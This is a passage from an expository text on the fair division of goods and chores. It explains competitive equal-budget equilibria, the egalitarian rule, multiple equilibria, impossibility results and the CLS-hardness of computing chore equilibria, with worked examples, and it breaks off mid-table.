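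Each budget corresponds to one type of problem. With a budget of 1, every agent who likes something can afford some of it and gains, so the problem is positive. With a budget of 0, nobody can gain, because an agent could double any share that gave a gain, and so double the gain, while staying within the budget. Everyone therefore gets zero utility, and the problem is null because the division is efficient. With a budget of −1, everyone loses. Because the division is efficient, no other division could bring everyone up to zero, so the problem is negative.

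Garg and McGlaughlin give a simple test for a problem's type. They set aside the harmless bads and divide everything else among the k agents so that the lowest utility is as high as possible. The problem is positive, null or negative according to the sign of that lowest utility. Finding it is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly. Rescaling one agent's values can change the size of this utility but not its sign.

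### How existence follows for each type

In a positive problem, consider only the divisions in which nobody loses. One of them has the largest product of the k agents' utilities, and all k utilities are positive there. As in the proof for goods alone, set

p_a = max_i u_ia/U_i,

where i ranges over these k agents. The same formula works for bads, where the highest ratio is the negative number closest to zero. As before, whoever receives an item has the highest ratio for it, and each of the k shares costs 1. The prices also ensure that r_i ≤ U_i ≤ s_i, so no bundle within the budget gives agent i more than U_i. The other agents take nothing.

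The argument that proved the competitive utilities unique for goods also applies here. To find the equilibrium with standard software, Boodaghians and colleagues allow at most one unit of each good and require at least one unit of each bad. The solution's prices then have the correct signs.

In a null problem, no feasible profile makes any of the k agents better off than zero without making someone worse off. A plane through the zero profile therefore separates the feasible profiles from those in which someone gains and nobody loses, which means that there are positive weights λ_i such that

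Σ_i λ_i U_i ≤ 0

in every division, where the sum covers all n agents, including those who like nothing. Setting p_a = max_i λ_i u_ia, also over all n agents, gives prices at which each share costs λ_i U_i = 0. Garg and McGlaughlin set every price to zero, but this works only if nobody likes any item, since a free good would attract unlimited demand. It does work when every item is a harmless bad, a case that the definition for bads alone had to exclude.

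In a negative problem, the proof from the efficient frontier still works, using only the profiles in which nobody gains. Every agent dislikes the pile as a whole, because an agent who didn't could take everything and nobody would lose. As before, the set F of profiles at least as bad as a feasible one therefore contains every profile with a high enough total disutility. The zero profile lies outside F because someone loses in every division. The largest product of disutilities on this part of the frontier is therefore positive, and the profile that attains it is a critical point. Setting p_a = max_i u_ia/|U_i|, over all n agents, gives prices at which each share costs U_i/|U_i| = −1.

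### From a shared gain to a shared loss

Bogomolnaia and colleagues give two examples in which agent 1 values a at 4 and b at −c, and agent 2 values a at 1 and b at −5. In one example c is 2, and in the other it is 5. Adding a case with c = 4 gives one problem of each type.

| c | Type | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share | Utilities | Prices of a and b | Price sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Positive | 3/4 of a, all of b | 1/4 of a | 1 and 1/4 | 4 and −2 | 2 |
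| 4 | Null | All of a and b | Nothing | 0 and 0 | 1 and −1 | 0 |
| 5 | Negative | All of a, 9/10 of b | 1/10 of b | −1/2 and −1/2 | 8 and −10 | −2 |

When c is 2, the efficient divisions in which both agents gain give agent 1 all of b and a fraction x of a. The utilities are 4x − 2 and 1 − x, and their product is largest at x = 3/4. Agent 1 pays 3 for its share of a and earns 2 from b, while agent 2 pays 1 for the rest of a. Dividing the two items separately would give each agent half of each item, for utilities of 1 and −2.

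When c is 4, agent 1 likes a as much as they dislike b. If agent 1 takes both items, neither agent gains or loses, and no other division helps one agent without hurting the other. At prices of 1 for a and −1 for b, agent 1 gets 4 units of utility for each unit of money spent on a and loses 4 for each unit of money earned by taking b. Agent 2 would get 1 from a and lose 5 from b, so agent 2 takes nothing.

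When c is 5, agent 1 takes all of a and a fraction x of b. The utilities are 4 − 5x and −5(1 − x). Both are negative when x is between 4/5 and 1, and in that range the product of the disutilities is largest at x = 9/10. Agent 1 earns 9 from b and spends 8 on a, while agent 2 earns 1 from the rest of b. In the table in the working paper by Bogomolnaia and colleagues, agent 2 gets a instead, but that would produce utilities of −4.5 and 0.5, not the −1/2 each that they report.

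Agent 1 takes some of both items in all three cases, so the prices must be proportional to agent 1's values. If we set the price of a to 1, the price of b is −c/4 and the budget is half their sum, (4 − c)/8. This budget falls smoothly through zero as c rises past 4. If we fix the budget at 1, the prices grow without limit in absolute value as c approaches 4 from below. At c = 3.9, the price of a is 80 and the price of b is −78.

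If we required the prices to add up to 2 in advance, we would find the equilibrium only when c is 2. Multiplying prices by a positive number can't turn a sum of 0 or −2 into 2. Multiplying them by −1 would reverse the sign of the sum, but both agents would then be paid to take a, which they like, so they would want unlimited amounts of it.

### Agents who like nothing

Even in a positive problem, the prices can sum to less than n. Suppose a third agent, who values a at −1 and b at −5, joins the other two when c is 2. Agent 3 does best by taking nothing, and no equally good share is cheaper. The first two agents keep the same shares, and the prices are still 4 and −2, so they sum to 2, although n is now 3. Scaling the prices up to 6 and −3 would give a sum of 3, but agent 1's share would then cost 1.5, more than the budget.

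When c is 5, agent 3 has to do some of b. The price of a is 12 and the price of b is −15, which add up to −3. Agent 1 takes all of a and does 13/15 of b, and the other two agents each do 1/15 of b. Each agent has a utility of −1/3. Whether an agent who likes nothing has to do any of the bad therefore depends on how much the others value the goods.

A manager can change the type of a problem by adding something desirable to a list of chores, which Bogomolnaia and colleagues call "sweetening the deal". In one of their examples, the disutilities of two chores are (1, 3) for agent 1 and (2, 1) for agent 2, and both agents value a third item, such as a cake, at λ. If λ is 4, each agent does the chore they mind less and gets half the cake, for a utility of 1. Each agent's utility is 0 if λ is 2 and −1/2 if λ is 1. The equilibrium at λ = 1 is unique, whereas there are three equilibria when the cake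 is worth nothing. Adding a desirable item can therefore determine which equilibrium the agents get even if it doesn't make up for the chores.

### Whether agents should gain or lose together

Bogomolnaia and colleagues define solidarity as the property that no agent gains while another loses. The rival rule described earlier, which gives each agent a share they value as much as the same fraction of the whole pile, doesn't have this property. It also needs a new definition when agents disagree about which items are good. In the example with values of (1, −2) and (−2, 1), the only efficient division gives both agents a utility of 1, but each values the whole pile at −1, so no fraction of it is worth 1 to them. Replacing the pile with another bundle y doesn't help, because the two agents' utilities from y add up to −(y_a + y_b), which is never positive, so they can't both be 1.

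The version that Bogomolnaia and colleagues use, the egalitarian rule, starts from the fair shares. It gives each agent the same fraction of the largest gain over their fair share that they could get in any division. For goods alone or bads alone, this is the same as the earlier rule. Here are the utilities of agents 1 and 2 in the worked examples:

| c | Fair shares | Competitive | Egalitarian |
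|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 and −2 | 1 and 1/4 | 16/7 and −5/7 |
| 4 | 0 and −2 | 0 and 0 | 1 and −5/4 |
| 5 | −1/2 and −2 | −1/2 and −1/2 | 2/5 and −7/5 |

Under the egalitarian rule, agent 1 gains and agent 2 loses in every row. This matters if the agents can turn down the whole pile, as heirs may be able to do with an indebted estate. Agent 1 would then accept the estate and agent 2 would refuse it. Under the competitive rule, both would accept when c is 2 and refuse when c is 5.

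Solidarity is less compelling if nobody can refuse, as with the tasks of an existing team. Zero utility then describes a situation that can't occur, and an equal split is a more natural starting point. The competitive rule never leaves anyone below their fair share, because an equal split is always within the budget, costing k/n, 0 or −1 depending on the type. But in all three rows agent 1 gets exactly their fair share, so agent 2 gets all the benefit of moving away from an equal split. The egalitarian rule divides this benefit between them.

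Solidarity also depends on which items the agents divide together. When c is 2, both agents gain if they divide a and b together. If they instead divide a this week and b the next, both gain from the first division and lose from the second. Each division therefore satisfies solidarity, but agent 2 loses overall.

The competitive rule isn't the only efficient rule with this property. Bogomolnaia and colleagues describe another, based on a solution from bargaining theory. In positive problems, it gives each of the k agents the same fraction of the highest utility they could get in any division. In negative problems, it gives all agents the same fraction of their worst possible utility. In the worked examples, it gives the same utilities as the competitive rule, but it doesn't satisfy independence of lost bids. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that if a rule is efficient, treats identical agents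 equally and satisfies both solidarity and independence of lost bids, its solutions include every competitive division. They don't know whether the proof needs solidarity.

The egalitarian rule also lacks independence of lost bids, which can hurt an agent with a strong dislike. When c is 2, the competitive rule gives agent 2 none of b, even if agent 2's disutility for b rises from 5 to 50. The egalitarian rule gives agent 2 a seventh of b when the disutility is 5, but almost a quarter when it is 50. The stronger dislike makes an equal split much worse for agent 2, so avoiding part of b counts as a larger gain, and the rule assigns agent 2 more of b.

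## Choosing among several equilibria for bads

In the running example, two flatmates who divide two chores by the equal-budget rule can end up with disutilities of 1 and 1, 3/4 and 3/2, or 3/2 and 3/4. All three divisions meet the definition, which gives no way to choose among them. Below, two divisions count as the same outcome if each agent's disutility is the same in both.

### How many outcomes there can be

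Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that the number of outcomes is always finite. For each outcome, they take a division without cycles and link each agent to the bads they do. If agents i and j share bad a, both must have the lowest ratio d_ia/D_i for it, so D_i/D_j = d_ia/d_ja. The pattern of links therefore determines the ratios of the disutilities within each linked group. If two different outcomes had the same pattern, some group would do the same bads in both, but all its members would be better off in one, so the other would be inefficient. Each pattern therefore gives at most one outcome, and there are finitely many patterns.

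With two agents and m bads there are at most 2m − 1 outcomes, and with n agents and two bads at most 2n − 1. In larger problems, the number can grow exponentially. For example, suppose n agents divide n − 1 chores. Each of the first n − 1 agents specializes in a different chore, with a disutility of 1 for that chore and 3 for every other. Agent n has a disutility of 1 for every chore.

Choose any group of q specialists, where q is at least 1. Each of them does q/(q + 1) of their own chore, and agent n does the rest of those chores. The other specialists do all of theirs. The group's chores pay (q + 1)/q each and the others pay 1, so agent n earns

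q × 1/(q + 1) × (q + 1)/q = 1.

Agent n suffers q/(q + 1) per unit of pay from the group's chores and 1 from the others, so it has no reason to switch. A specialist suffers at most 1 per unit of pay from their own chore and at least 1.5 from anyone else's, because no chore pays more than 2. Every non-empty group therefore gives an equilibrium, which makes 2^(n−1) − 1 outcomes. With six agents and five chores there are 31:

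| Specialists helped | Number of outcomes | Pay for each of their chores | Disutility of agent 6 and of each specialist helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 10 | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 10 | 4/3 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5/4 | 4/5 |
| 5 | 1 | 6/5 | 5/6 |

A specialist without help has a disutility of 1. Each specialist would most like to be the only one with help, and agent 6 would most like to help only one specialist. Agent 6's fair share is 5/6, so agent 6 gains nothing from the symmetric outcome in which every specialist gets help.

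For general n and m, Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that there can be as many as 2^min(n, m) − 1 outcomes. Their 2017 papers instead give 2^(n−1) − 1 when n = m, but the version published in 2019 drops this exception. The running example supports the later figure, since it has three outcomes with n = m = 2, while the earlier formula gives only one.

Neither formula is an upper limit on the number of outcomes. In a version of the running example with three agents and three chores, each agent has a disutility of 1 for their own chore and 2 for each of the others. In one outcome, everyone does their own chore. In the other outcomes, one or more agents do their own chore and help one or more of the rest, and each helper's disutility is twice that of the agents they help. If agent 2 helps agent 1, for instance, the disutilities are 3/4, 3/2 and 1, at prices of 4/3, 2/3 and 1. There are 12 ways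 to choose the helpers and the agents they help, so this problem has at least 13 outcomes, while the 2019 formula gives 7. Bogomolnaia and colleagues offer no guess about the maximum.

### Finding every outcome for two agents

With two agents, we can find all the outcomes by hand. We merge any bads with the same ratio d_1k/d_2k, then list the bads in increasing order of this ratio. In an efficient division, agent 1 does the bads at the start of the list and agent 2 does those at the end, and they share at most one bad in between. This leaves 2m − 1 candidates to test.

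- **A cut after bad k**, where the agents share nothing, is competitive if D_1/D_2 is at least d_1k/d_2k and at most the ratio for the next bad.
- **Sharing bad k** is competitive for some split if |A/d_1k − B/d_2k| < 1, where A is agent 1's disutility from all the bads before k and B is agent 2's from all the bads after it.

The second test comes from the equal budgets. If bad k pays 1, the earlier bads pay A/d_1k in total and the later ones pay B/d_2k. When agent 1 does a fraction x of bad k, both agents earn the same if A/d_1k + x = B/d_2k + 1 − x, so

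x = (1 + B/d_2k − A/d_1k)/2.

The test checks that x is between 0 and 1.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues give an example with three bads, a, b and c, listed in the order the method needs. Agent 1's disutilities are (1, 1, 3) and agent 2's are (2, 1, 1), so the ratios of agent 1's disutility to agent 2's are 1/2, 1 and 3.

| Candidate | Test | Result | D_1 and D_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a | 0 and 1 differ by 1 | Fails | – |
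| Cut after a | 1/2 is between 1/2 and 1 | Passes | 1 and 2 |
| Share b | 1 and 1 differ by 0 | Passes, x = 1/2 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Cut after b | 2 is between 1 and 3 | Passes | 2 and 1 |
| Share c | 2/3 and 0 differ by 2/3 | Passes, x = 1/6 | 2.5 and 0.83 |

With two agents, the number of competitive outcomes is odd except in borderline cases, so four is unusual. The Nash product is zero at both ends of the efficient frontier, so it has one more local maximum than local minima in between. Outside borderline cases, the maxima are the outcomes that share a bad and the minima are the competitive cuts. The example is borderline because sharing a only just fails to be competitive and the cut after a is only just competitive. If agent 2's disutility for a rises slightly above 2, both are competitive and there are five outcomes, but if it falls slightly below 2, neither is and there are three.

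The number of equilibria is also odd in almost all problems with two bads, and Bogomolnaia and colleagues conjecture that the same is true for any n and m. Gavrilovich, Moulin and colleagues state this general result and outline a topological proof in *Competitive fair division of bads, hairy ball theorem and concentration effects*. They treat the slope of the Nash product as a vector field on the surface of a ball, and each equilibrium as a point where the field is zero. The total number of these points is even, and one of them is the single equilibrium for goods, so the number for bads is odd.

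Gavrilovich and colleagues also find that having several outcomes matters less when two agents divide many small bads. Suppose the disutilities are independent random numbers, drawn uniformly and rescaled so that each agent's add up to 1. As the number of bads grows, the probability that every outcome gives both agents a disutility close to 1/3 approaches 1. An equal split would give each agent 1/2.

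### Finding every outcome for two bads

With two bads, we instead order the agents by r_i = d_ia/d_ib. In a cut after agent i, the first i agents share a equally and the rest share b equally. This is competitive if i/(n − i) is between r_i and r_{i+1}. There is also a competitive outcome in which agent i does some of both bads if r_i is strictly between (i − 1)/(n − i + 1) and i/(n − i). The upper limit is infinite when i = n.

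Take three agents with disutilities of (1, 3), (1, 1) and (5, 1). Their ratios are 1/3, 1 and 5, the two cut points are 1/2 and 2, and all five candidates pass:

| Who does what | Prices of a and b | Disutilities of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 does a and some of b | 0.75 and 2.25 | 1.33, 0.44, 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Agent 1 does a, the others do b | 1 and 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
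| Agent 2 does some of each | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Agents 1 and 2 do a, agent 3 does b | 2 and 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.25 |
| Agent 3 does b and some of a | 2.5 and 0.5 | 0.4, 0.4, 2 | 0.32 |

Agent 3's disutility is more than four times as high in the last row as in the first. For agents 1 and 2, the last row is the best of the five.

### Picking one outcome

Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the outcome with the largest product of disutilities, which is almost always unique. They call this choice natural but give no fairness argument for it. In the table above, this outcome is the last row, where agent 3 gets exactly their fair share and the other two agents get all the gains.

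Chaudhury, Kroer and colleagues (2025), in *Tâtonnement Dynamics for Fisher Markets with Chores*, give a different reason for choosing the outcome with the largest product. It is always locally stable under a modified form of the pay adjustment described earlier, meaning that prices return to it after a small disturbance. The modification is needed because if each price responds only to its own chore's excess demand, prices can move away from an equilibrium however close to it they start. Chaudhury and colleagues therefore subtract the average excess demand from each chore's, which keeps the sum of the prices constant, and prove that this process converges to an equilibrium.

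This is a weak reason for choosing it over other stable outcomes. Chaudhury and colleagues prove that an equilibrium is stable exactly when the links between agents and their best-paying chores connect all agents and chores into one group. The first, third and last rows of the table meet this condition, so stability rules out only the two cuts. Stability also matters only if prices adjust by trial and error, which they don't when a website calculates the division.

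For two agents or two bads, Bogomolnaia and colleagues also suggest the median outcome (the third row of the table). In these cases the efficient, envy-free divisions have a natural order and the number of outcomes is normally odd, so there is one in the middle. In the earlier example with six chores and 11 outcomes, the median gives both agents a disutility of 4. Four other outcomes tie for the largest product, 18, with disutilities for agent 1 ranging from 1.5 to 12. The median has no obvious equivalent in larger problems, whereas the largest product is defined for any number of agents and bads. But *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* implies that finding the largest product is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium.

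Both selections can jump when an agent's report changes slightly. The next table shows the example with three bads again, varying only agent 2's disutility for a. Each cell in the last three columns gives the disutilities of agents 1 and 2. The last column is for the egalitarian rule, discussed below.

| Agent 2's disutility for a | Number of outcomes | Median | Largest product | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
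| 1.9 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.69 and 1.31 |
| 2.1 | 5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.65 and 1.35 |
| 3.9 | 5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.38 and 1.62 |
| 4.1 | 5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.74 and 3.05 | 1.35 and 1.65 |

The median jumps when the disutility passes 2, and the largest product jumps when it passes 4. The second jump is especially hard on agent 2, who does none of a in the first three rows. A slightly stronger dislike of a then makes the rule assign agent 2 about a quarter of it, which doubles agent 2's disutility.

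### Why jumps are hard to avoid

A rule is continuous if small changes in the disutilities cause only small changes in the outcome. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that with at least four agents and at least two bads, no rule that always returns a single outcome can be efficient, envy-free and continuous. (The introduction to *Competitive division of a mixed manna* states the result for three agents, but the formal result requires four.) Competitive outcomes are efficient and envy-free, so no rule that selects one of them can be continuous. The result also applies to many other rules, because most efficient and envy-free divisions are not competitive.

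The proof uses problems in which the efficient, envy-free divisions form separate pieces. Suppose the disutilities for a and b are (1, 5), (1, 4), (4, 1) and (5, 1). Agent 1 minds a the least relative to b, so in an efficient division agent 1 does some of b only if nobody else does any of a. Agent 1 then does all of a and a fraction y of b, and the others must share the rest of b equally to avoid envying each other. Two more conditions limit y:

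- Agent 1 doesn't envy the others if 1 + 5y ≤ 5(1 − y)/3, so y is at most 1/10.
- Agent 2 doesn't envy agent 1 if 4(1 − y)/3 ≤ 1 + 4y, so y is at least 1/16.

If agent 1 does any of b, its disutility is therefore at least 1 + 5/16, or about 1.31. If agent 1 does only a, its disutility is at most 1. No efficient, envy-free division gives agent 1 a disutility between these two values. The same is true of agent 4, with the bads reversed. The two agents can't both be above the gap, because agent 1 would then have to do all of a while agent 4 did some of it.

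If a rule puts agent 1 below the gap, we gradually change the disutilities of agents 3 and 4 to (1, 2) and (2, 1). The gap doesn't move, because it depends only on agents 1 and 2, but the divisions below it eventually disappear. For example, if agents 1 and 2 each did half of a and the others each did half of b, agent 3 would now have a disutility of 1 and would envy agent 1, whose share would give agent 3 a disutility of only 1/2. After the change, every efficient, envy-free division puts agent 1 above the gap, so the rule must have jumped across it. If the rule puts agent 4 below the gap instead, we change the disutilities of agents 1 and 2.

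With two agents, the set of efficient and envy-free divisions is always connected. With n agents and two bads, it can have as many as (2n + 1)/3 connected components, rounded down.

A rule can satisfy any two of efficiency, envy-freeness and continuity. A rule that selects one of the competitive outcomes is efficient and envy-free, the egalitarian rule is efficient and continuous, and splitting every bad equally is envy-free and continuous.

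### When there is less work to do

If a chore gets smaller, it seems reasonable that nobody should end up worse off. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that no efficient rule with a single outcome can ensure this while guaranteeing everyone their fair share. Their example has two agents and two chores, a and b. The first agent has disutility 1 for a and 4 for b, and the second has disutility 4 for a and 1 for b.

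The disutility profile (1, 1), where each agent does the chore they mind less, is efficient, so no efficient rule can give both agents disutility above 1. Suppose the rule gives agent 1 at most 1, and then shrink a to a ninth of its size. The disutilities of chores a and b become (1/9, 4) for agent 1 and (4/9, 1) for agent 2. Agent 2's fair share is now (4/9 + 1)/2 = 13/18, so agent 2 can do at most 13/18 of b. Agent 1 must do at least 5/18 of b, for a disutility of at least 4 × 5/18 = 10/9. Agent 1 is therefore worse off, although there is less work. If the rule instead gives agent 2 at most 1, shrinking b makes agent 2 worse off in the same way.

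Little of the work that agent 1 finds easy is left, and the fair-share guarantee stops agent 2 from taking on all the remaining work. The equal-budget rule now has only one outcome, in which agent 1's disutility is about 2.06. Under the egalitarian rule, agent 1's disutility rises from 1 to about 1.71. Agent 1 would therefore have a reason to oppose buying a machine that did most of a. The equal-budget rule has an advantage over the egalitarian rule when goods are added, but it has no corresponding advantage for bads.

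### The egalitarian rule for bads

The egalitarian rule gives every agent the same fraction θ of their disutility for the whole pile, and makes θ as small as possible. Such a division always exists. When the largest of the agents' fractions is as small as it can be, all the fractions must be equal, because an agent with a smaller fraction could take on a little work from each agent with the largest fraction and so lower the maximum. The division is also efficient, by a similar argument. There is only one such outcome, because a second one with a higher θ would be worse for everyone.

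The outcome varies continuously with the disutilities, as the last column of the earlier table illustrates. The rule gives every agent a share of any gains over an equal split. It also never makes anyone worse off when another agent joins, since the newcomer could do nothing and leave θ unchanged.

The main drawback is envy. Suppose three agents have disutilities of (1, 3), (1, 1) and (5, 1) for chores a and b. Their total disutilities are 4, 2 and 6, and θ is 1/6. Agent 1 does two thirds of a, agent 2 does one third, and agent 3 does all of b. Agents 1 and 2 dislike a equally, but agent 1 does twice as much of it because agent 1 also strongly dislikes b, even though neither of them does any of b. Agent 1 therefore envies agent 2. In one outcome of the equal-budget rule, agent 3 still does all of b, but agents 1 and 2 each do half of a.

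### Reports about chores an agent does not do

For bads, a lost bid is the disutility an agent reports for a bad they don't receive. A rule is independent of lost bids if a division it selects stays selected when a lost bid is raised. The competitive rule has this property because d_ia/D_i is already at least p_a, and raising d_ia increases the ratio. Lowering d_ia also leaves the division selected as long as the ratio stays at or above p_a.

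Agents can easily misreport lost bids, since it is hard to check how much someone would have disliked a chore they never did. Under the egalitarian rule, agents gain by understating their dislike of chores they avoid and overstating their dislike of chores they do, provided the changes are too small to alter who does what. In the earlier table, agent 2 does none of a under this rule, yet their disutility would be 1.35 if they reported 2.1 for a and 1.65 if they reported 4.1. Under the competitive rule, an agent can also gain by misreporting their dislike of a chore they do, but whether to overstate or understate it depends on everyone's reports, so a successful lie requires more information. No efficient rule that treats identical agents equally can rule out all profitable lies.

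Independence of lost bids comes close to defining the competitive rule. For bads alone, Bogomolnaia and colleagues don't need the solidarity property from their theorem on mixed collections. If an efficient rule is independent of lost bids, and either guarantees fair shares or treats identical agents equally, its solutions include every competitive division. (They assume that a rule ignores the scale of each agent's numbers and doesn't distinguish between divisions that give everyone the same disutility.)

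The running example illustrates the proof. In one competitive division, agent 1 does three quarters of a and agent 2 does everything else. Their disutilities are 3/4 and 3/2, and the prices of the two bads are 4/3 and 2/3.

1. Replace each agent's disutilities with the prices multiplied by that agent's D_i. This gives (1, 1/2) for agent 1 and (2, 1) for agent 2.
2. The agents now have the same preferences, so either fairness condition gives each of them half of their disutility for the pile, which is 3/4 for agent 1 and 3/2 for agent 2. The competitive division produces exactly these totals, so the rule must select it.
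3. Raise agent 1's disutility for b from 1/2 to its true value of 2. Agent 1 does none of b, so this is a lost bid and the division remains selected.

The same steps work for any competitive division, because a lost bid is never below D_i p_a.

By this theorem, the competitive rule is the only single-valued rule with these properties for goods. No single-valued rule has them all for bads, because any rule that did would have to return all three outcomes in the running example. Once a website picks one of the competitive outcomes, lost bids can affect the outcome again. In the earlier table, agent 2 does none of a under the median selection, but can reduce their disutility from 1.5 to 1 by reporting 1.9 instead of 2.1 for a.

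In May 2017, Bogomolnaia and colleagues called the egalitarian rule the more practical choice for bads. In the 2019 version, they concluded instead that neither rule is better in every respect. The egalitarian rule suits a group that wants one predictable answer and expects its reports to be imprecise. The competitive rule suits people who will compare their loads, as flatmates do, and can agree in advance on how to choose among its possible outcomes.

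## Computing an equilibrium

For goods, a computer can find an exact competitive division in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The simplest way is to maximize Σ_i log U_i with a standard convex solver. The solver also returns the prices, as the multipliers on the constraint that each good be fully handed out. Combinatorial methods instead raise prices in discrete steps while tracking how money flows from agents to goods. Kroer and colleagues credit Nikhil Devanur and three co-authors with such a method in 2008, and James Orlin with a strongly polynomial one in 2010. The number of arithmetic operations in a strongly polynomial method depends only on the numbers of agents and goods.

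General convex solvers become slow on large problems, so researchers have developed simpler methods for goods. In one of these, proportional response, each agent divides their budget among the goods, and the price of a good is the total spent on it. In each later round, each agent spends on each good in proportion to the utility they got from it in the previous round. Suppose both agents in the running example start by spending 1/2 on each good. Agent 1's spending on a then falls towards zero (1/3, 1/5, 1/9, ...), while both prices stay at 1.

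### What the hardness result for bads says

Nobody knows a comparable method for bads. In November 2026, Qian Liu and colleagues proved in *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* that finding an exact equilibrium is CLS-complete, and Kroer and colleagues independently proved the same result.

CLS, or continuous local search, contains search problems that are certain to have a solution both by a fixed-point argument and because a process of local improvement must eventually stop. Both arguments apply to finding an equilibrium for bads. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that one exists, and so does climbing Ψ, the logarithm of the product of the agents' minimum disutilities at given prices. Neither argument gives a practical bound on the number of steps. Earlier work placed the problem in CLS, and the new proofs show that it is as hard as any other problem there.

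A polynomial-time algorithm for bads would therefore give one for every problem in CLS. One of these problems is finding a Nash equilibrium of a congestion game, in which players choose among routes that slow down as more players use them. Such an algorithm would also contradict standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of solving linear equations with small random errors.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a typical list of chores is hard to divide. The theorem also differs from the NP-hardness result for agents who cannot do some bads, because here an equilibrium always exists and the difficulty is in finding it.

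### How a quadratic problem becomes a division of bads

Both proofs start from a problem known to be CLS-complete. Given a quadratic function of several variables, each between 0 and 1, the task is to find a point where no small change in a single variable raises the function at more than a negligible rate. *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* encodes the variables in price ratios and the quadratic function in Ψ.

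A small example with one variable x shows how this works. Agent 1 has disutilities of 1 for a and 1.1 for b, and agent 2 has a disutility of 1 for each. Let

p_b/p_a = 1 + 0.1x,

with the prices adding up to 2. For any x between 0 and 1, a is a best-paying bad for agent 1 and b is one for agent 2. If they must earn B_1 and B_2, then

Ψ = −B_1 log p_a − B_2 log p_b.

If both requirements are 1, expanding the logarithms gives Ψ ≈ 0.0025x². The terms proportional to x cancel because the price sum is fixed. To add a linear term, we can change the requirements. If agent 1 must earn 0.98 and agent 2 must earn 1.02, then Ψ ≈ 0.0025(x² − 0.8x). This market has three equilibria:

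| x | Prices of a and b | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share | Slope of x² − 0.8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.98 of a | 0.02 of a, all of b | −0.8 |
| 0.41 | 0.98 and 1.02 | All of a | All of b | About 0 |
| 1 | 0.952 and 1.048 | All of a, 0.026 of b | 0.974 of b | 1.2 |

These are the points where a small change in x doesn't help. At 0 and 1, x can only move inward, which lowers the function, and near 0.4 the function is flat. Computing x from the two prices in an equilibrium therefore gives a solution of the quadratic problem.

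With v variables, the construction starts with v + 1 agents and v + 1 bads, and Ψ is then approximately a fixed multiple of the sum of all the squared differences (x_j − x_l)². To produce other quadratic functions, the proof must subtract a chosen amount of each squared difference. It does this with small groups of three extra agents and two extra bads. Such a group forces the price of one new bad to be proportional to the larger of two existing prices, which adds a multiple of −|s| to Ψ, where s is the logarithm of the ratio of those two prices. Absolute values can be combined into a square using the identity

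−s²/2 = −b|s| − (|s| − b)²/2 + b²/2.

The last term is constant, and the middle term is again a negative square, but of a smaller number if b is well chosen. For example, if s is between −1 and 1 and b is 1/2, then |s| − b is between −1/2 and 1/2. Applying the identity with b = 1/4 halves the range again, and a short chain of these groups makes the remainder negligible.

Kroer and colleagues instead rewrite the quadratic problem so that its constraints limit the differences between variables. They then build these limits into the disutilities and use the quadratic function's weights as earning requirements.

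### Whether the result covers equal budgets

Both proofs use unequal earning requirements. *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* adjusts the original agents' requirements to produce the linear term, as in the example, and roughly halves the extra agents' requirements at each step of a chain. Its supplies of the bads also differ, but changing units makes them equal. Kroer and colleagues use only two different requirements, 1 and 2^k, and one unit of every bad.

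Replacing an agent who must earn 2^k with 2^k identical agents who must each earn 1 would stop the translation from taking polynomial time, because k grows with the length of the quadratic problem and the number of agents would therefore grow exponentially. Finding an equilibrium with equal budgets is in CLS, but neither proof shows that it is CLS-complete. A fast algorithm for flatmates with equal duties therefore remains possible, though it would have to rely on the budgets being equal.

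### Exact methods for few agents or few bads

If the number of agents or the number of bads is fixed, Brânzei and Sandomirskiy's algorithm finds every competitive disutility profile in strongly polynomial time. A group can then compare all the equilibria before choosing one.

The two-agent method, which tests 2m − 1 candidates, shows why a fixed number of agents helps. With more agents, we can compare them two at a time. For each pair, we list the bads in order of their disutility ratios, and there are again at most 2m − 1 places to divide the list. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of patterns to test is at most

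(2m − 1)^{n(n−1)/2}.

Each pattern determines the price ratios within every linked group, requiring payments to balance then fixes the prices, and a maximum-flow calculation finds the shares. With ten bads, three agents give at most 6,859 patterns, but five agents give about six trillion. If there are few bads, we can compare them in pairs instead, which swaps n and m in the formula. Enumeration takes polynomial time when the number of agents or the number of bads is fixed, but it is practical only when one of these numbers is very small.

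### Chores with two characteristics

Kroer and colleagues also found a fast exact algorithm for disutility matrices of rank at most two. The rank is at most two when every agent's disutilities have the form

d_ia = v_i f_a + w_i g_a,

where f_a and g_a describe the bad and v_i and w_i describe the agent. For example, f_a could be the time a chore takes and g_a the physical effort, with each flatmate giving a weight to each. Any problem with two agents or two bads also qualifies.

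Their example has three agents who must each earn 1. We can think of them as dividing three chores that take the same time and require efforts of 7, 4 and 2. Agent 1 cares only about time, agent 3 only about effort, and agent 2 about both.

| | Chore a | Chore b | Chore c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Agent 3 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

The algorithm first orders the agents and chores so that the ratio of disutilities for each pair of neighboring chores never falls from one agent to the next. Here the ratios for a and b are 1, 3/2 and 7/4, and those for b and c are 1, 3/2 and 2, so the order is already correct.

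It then chooses one agent for each boundary between neighboring chores and sets prices that make this agent indifferent between the two chores. To update the choice, it adds up the prices of the chores before the boundary and finds the first agent at which the running total of the agents' requirements (1, 2 or 3) reaches that sum.

| Round | Agents chosen for the a–b and b–c boundaries | Prices of a, b and c | Price totals at the boundaries | Updated agents |
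|---|---|---|---|---|
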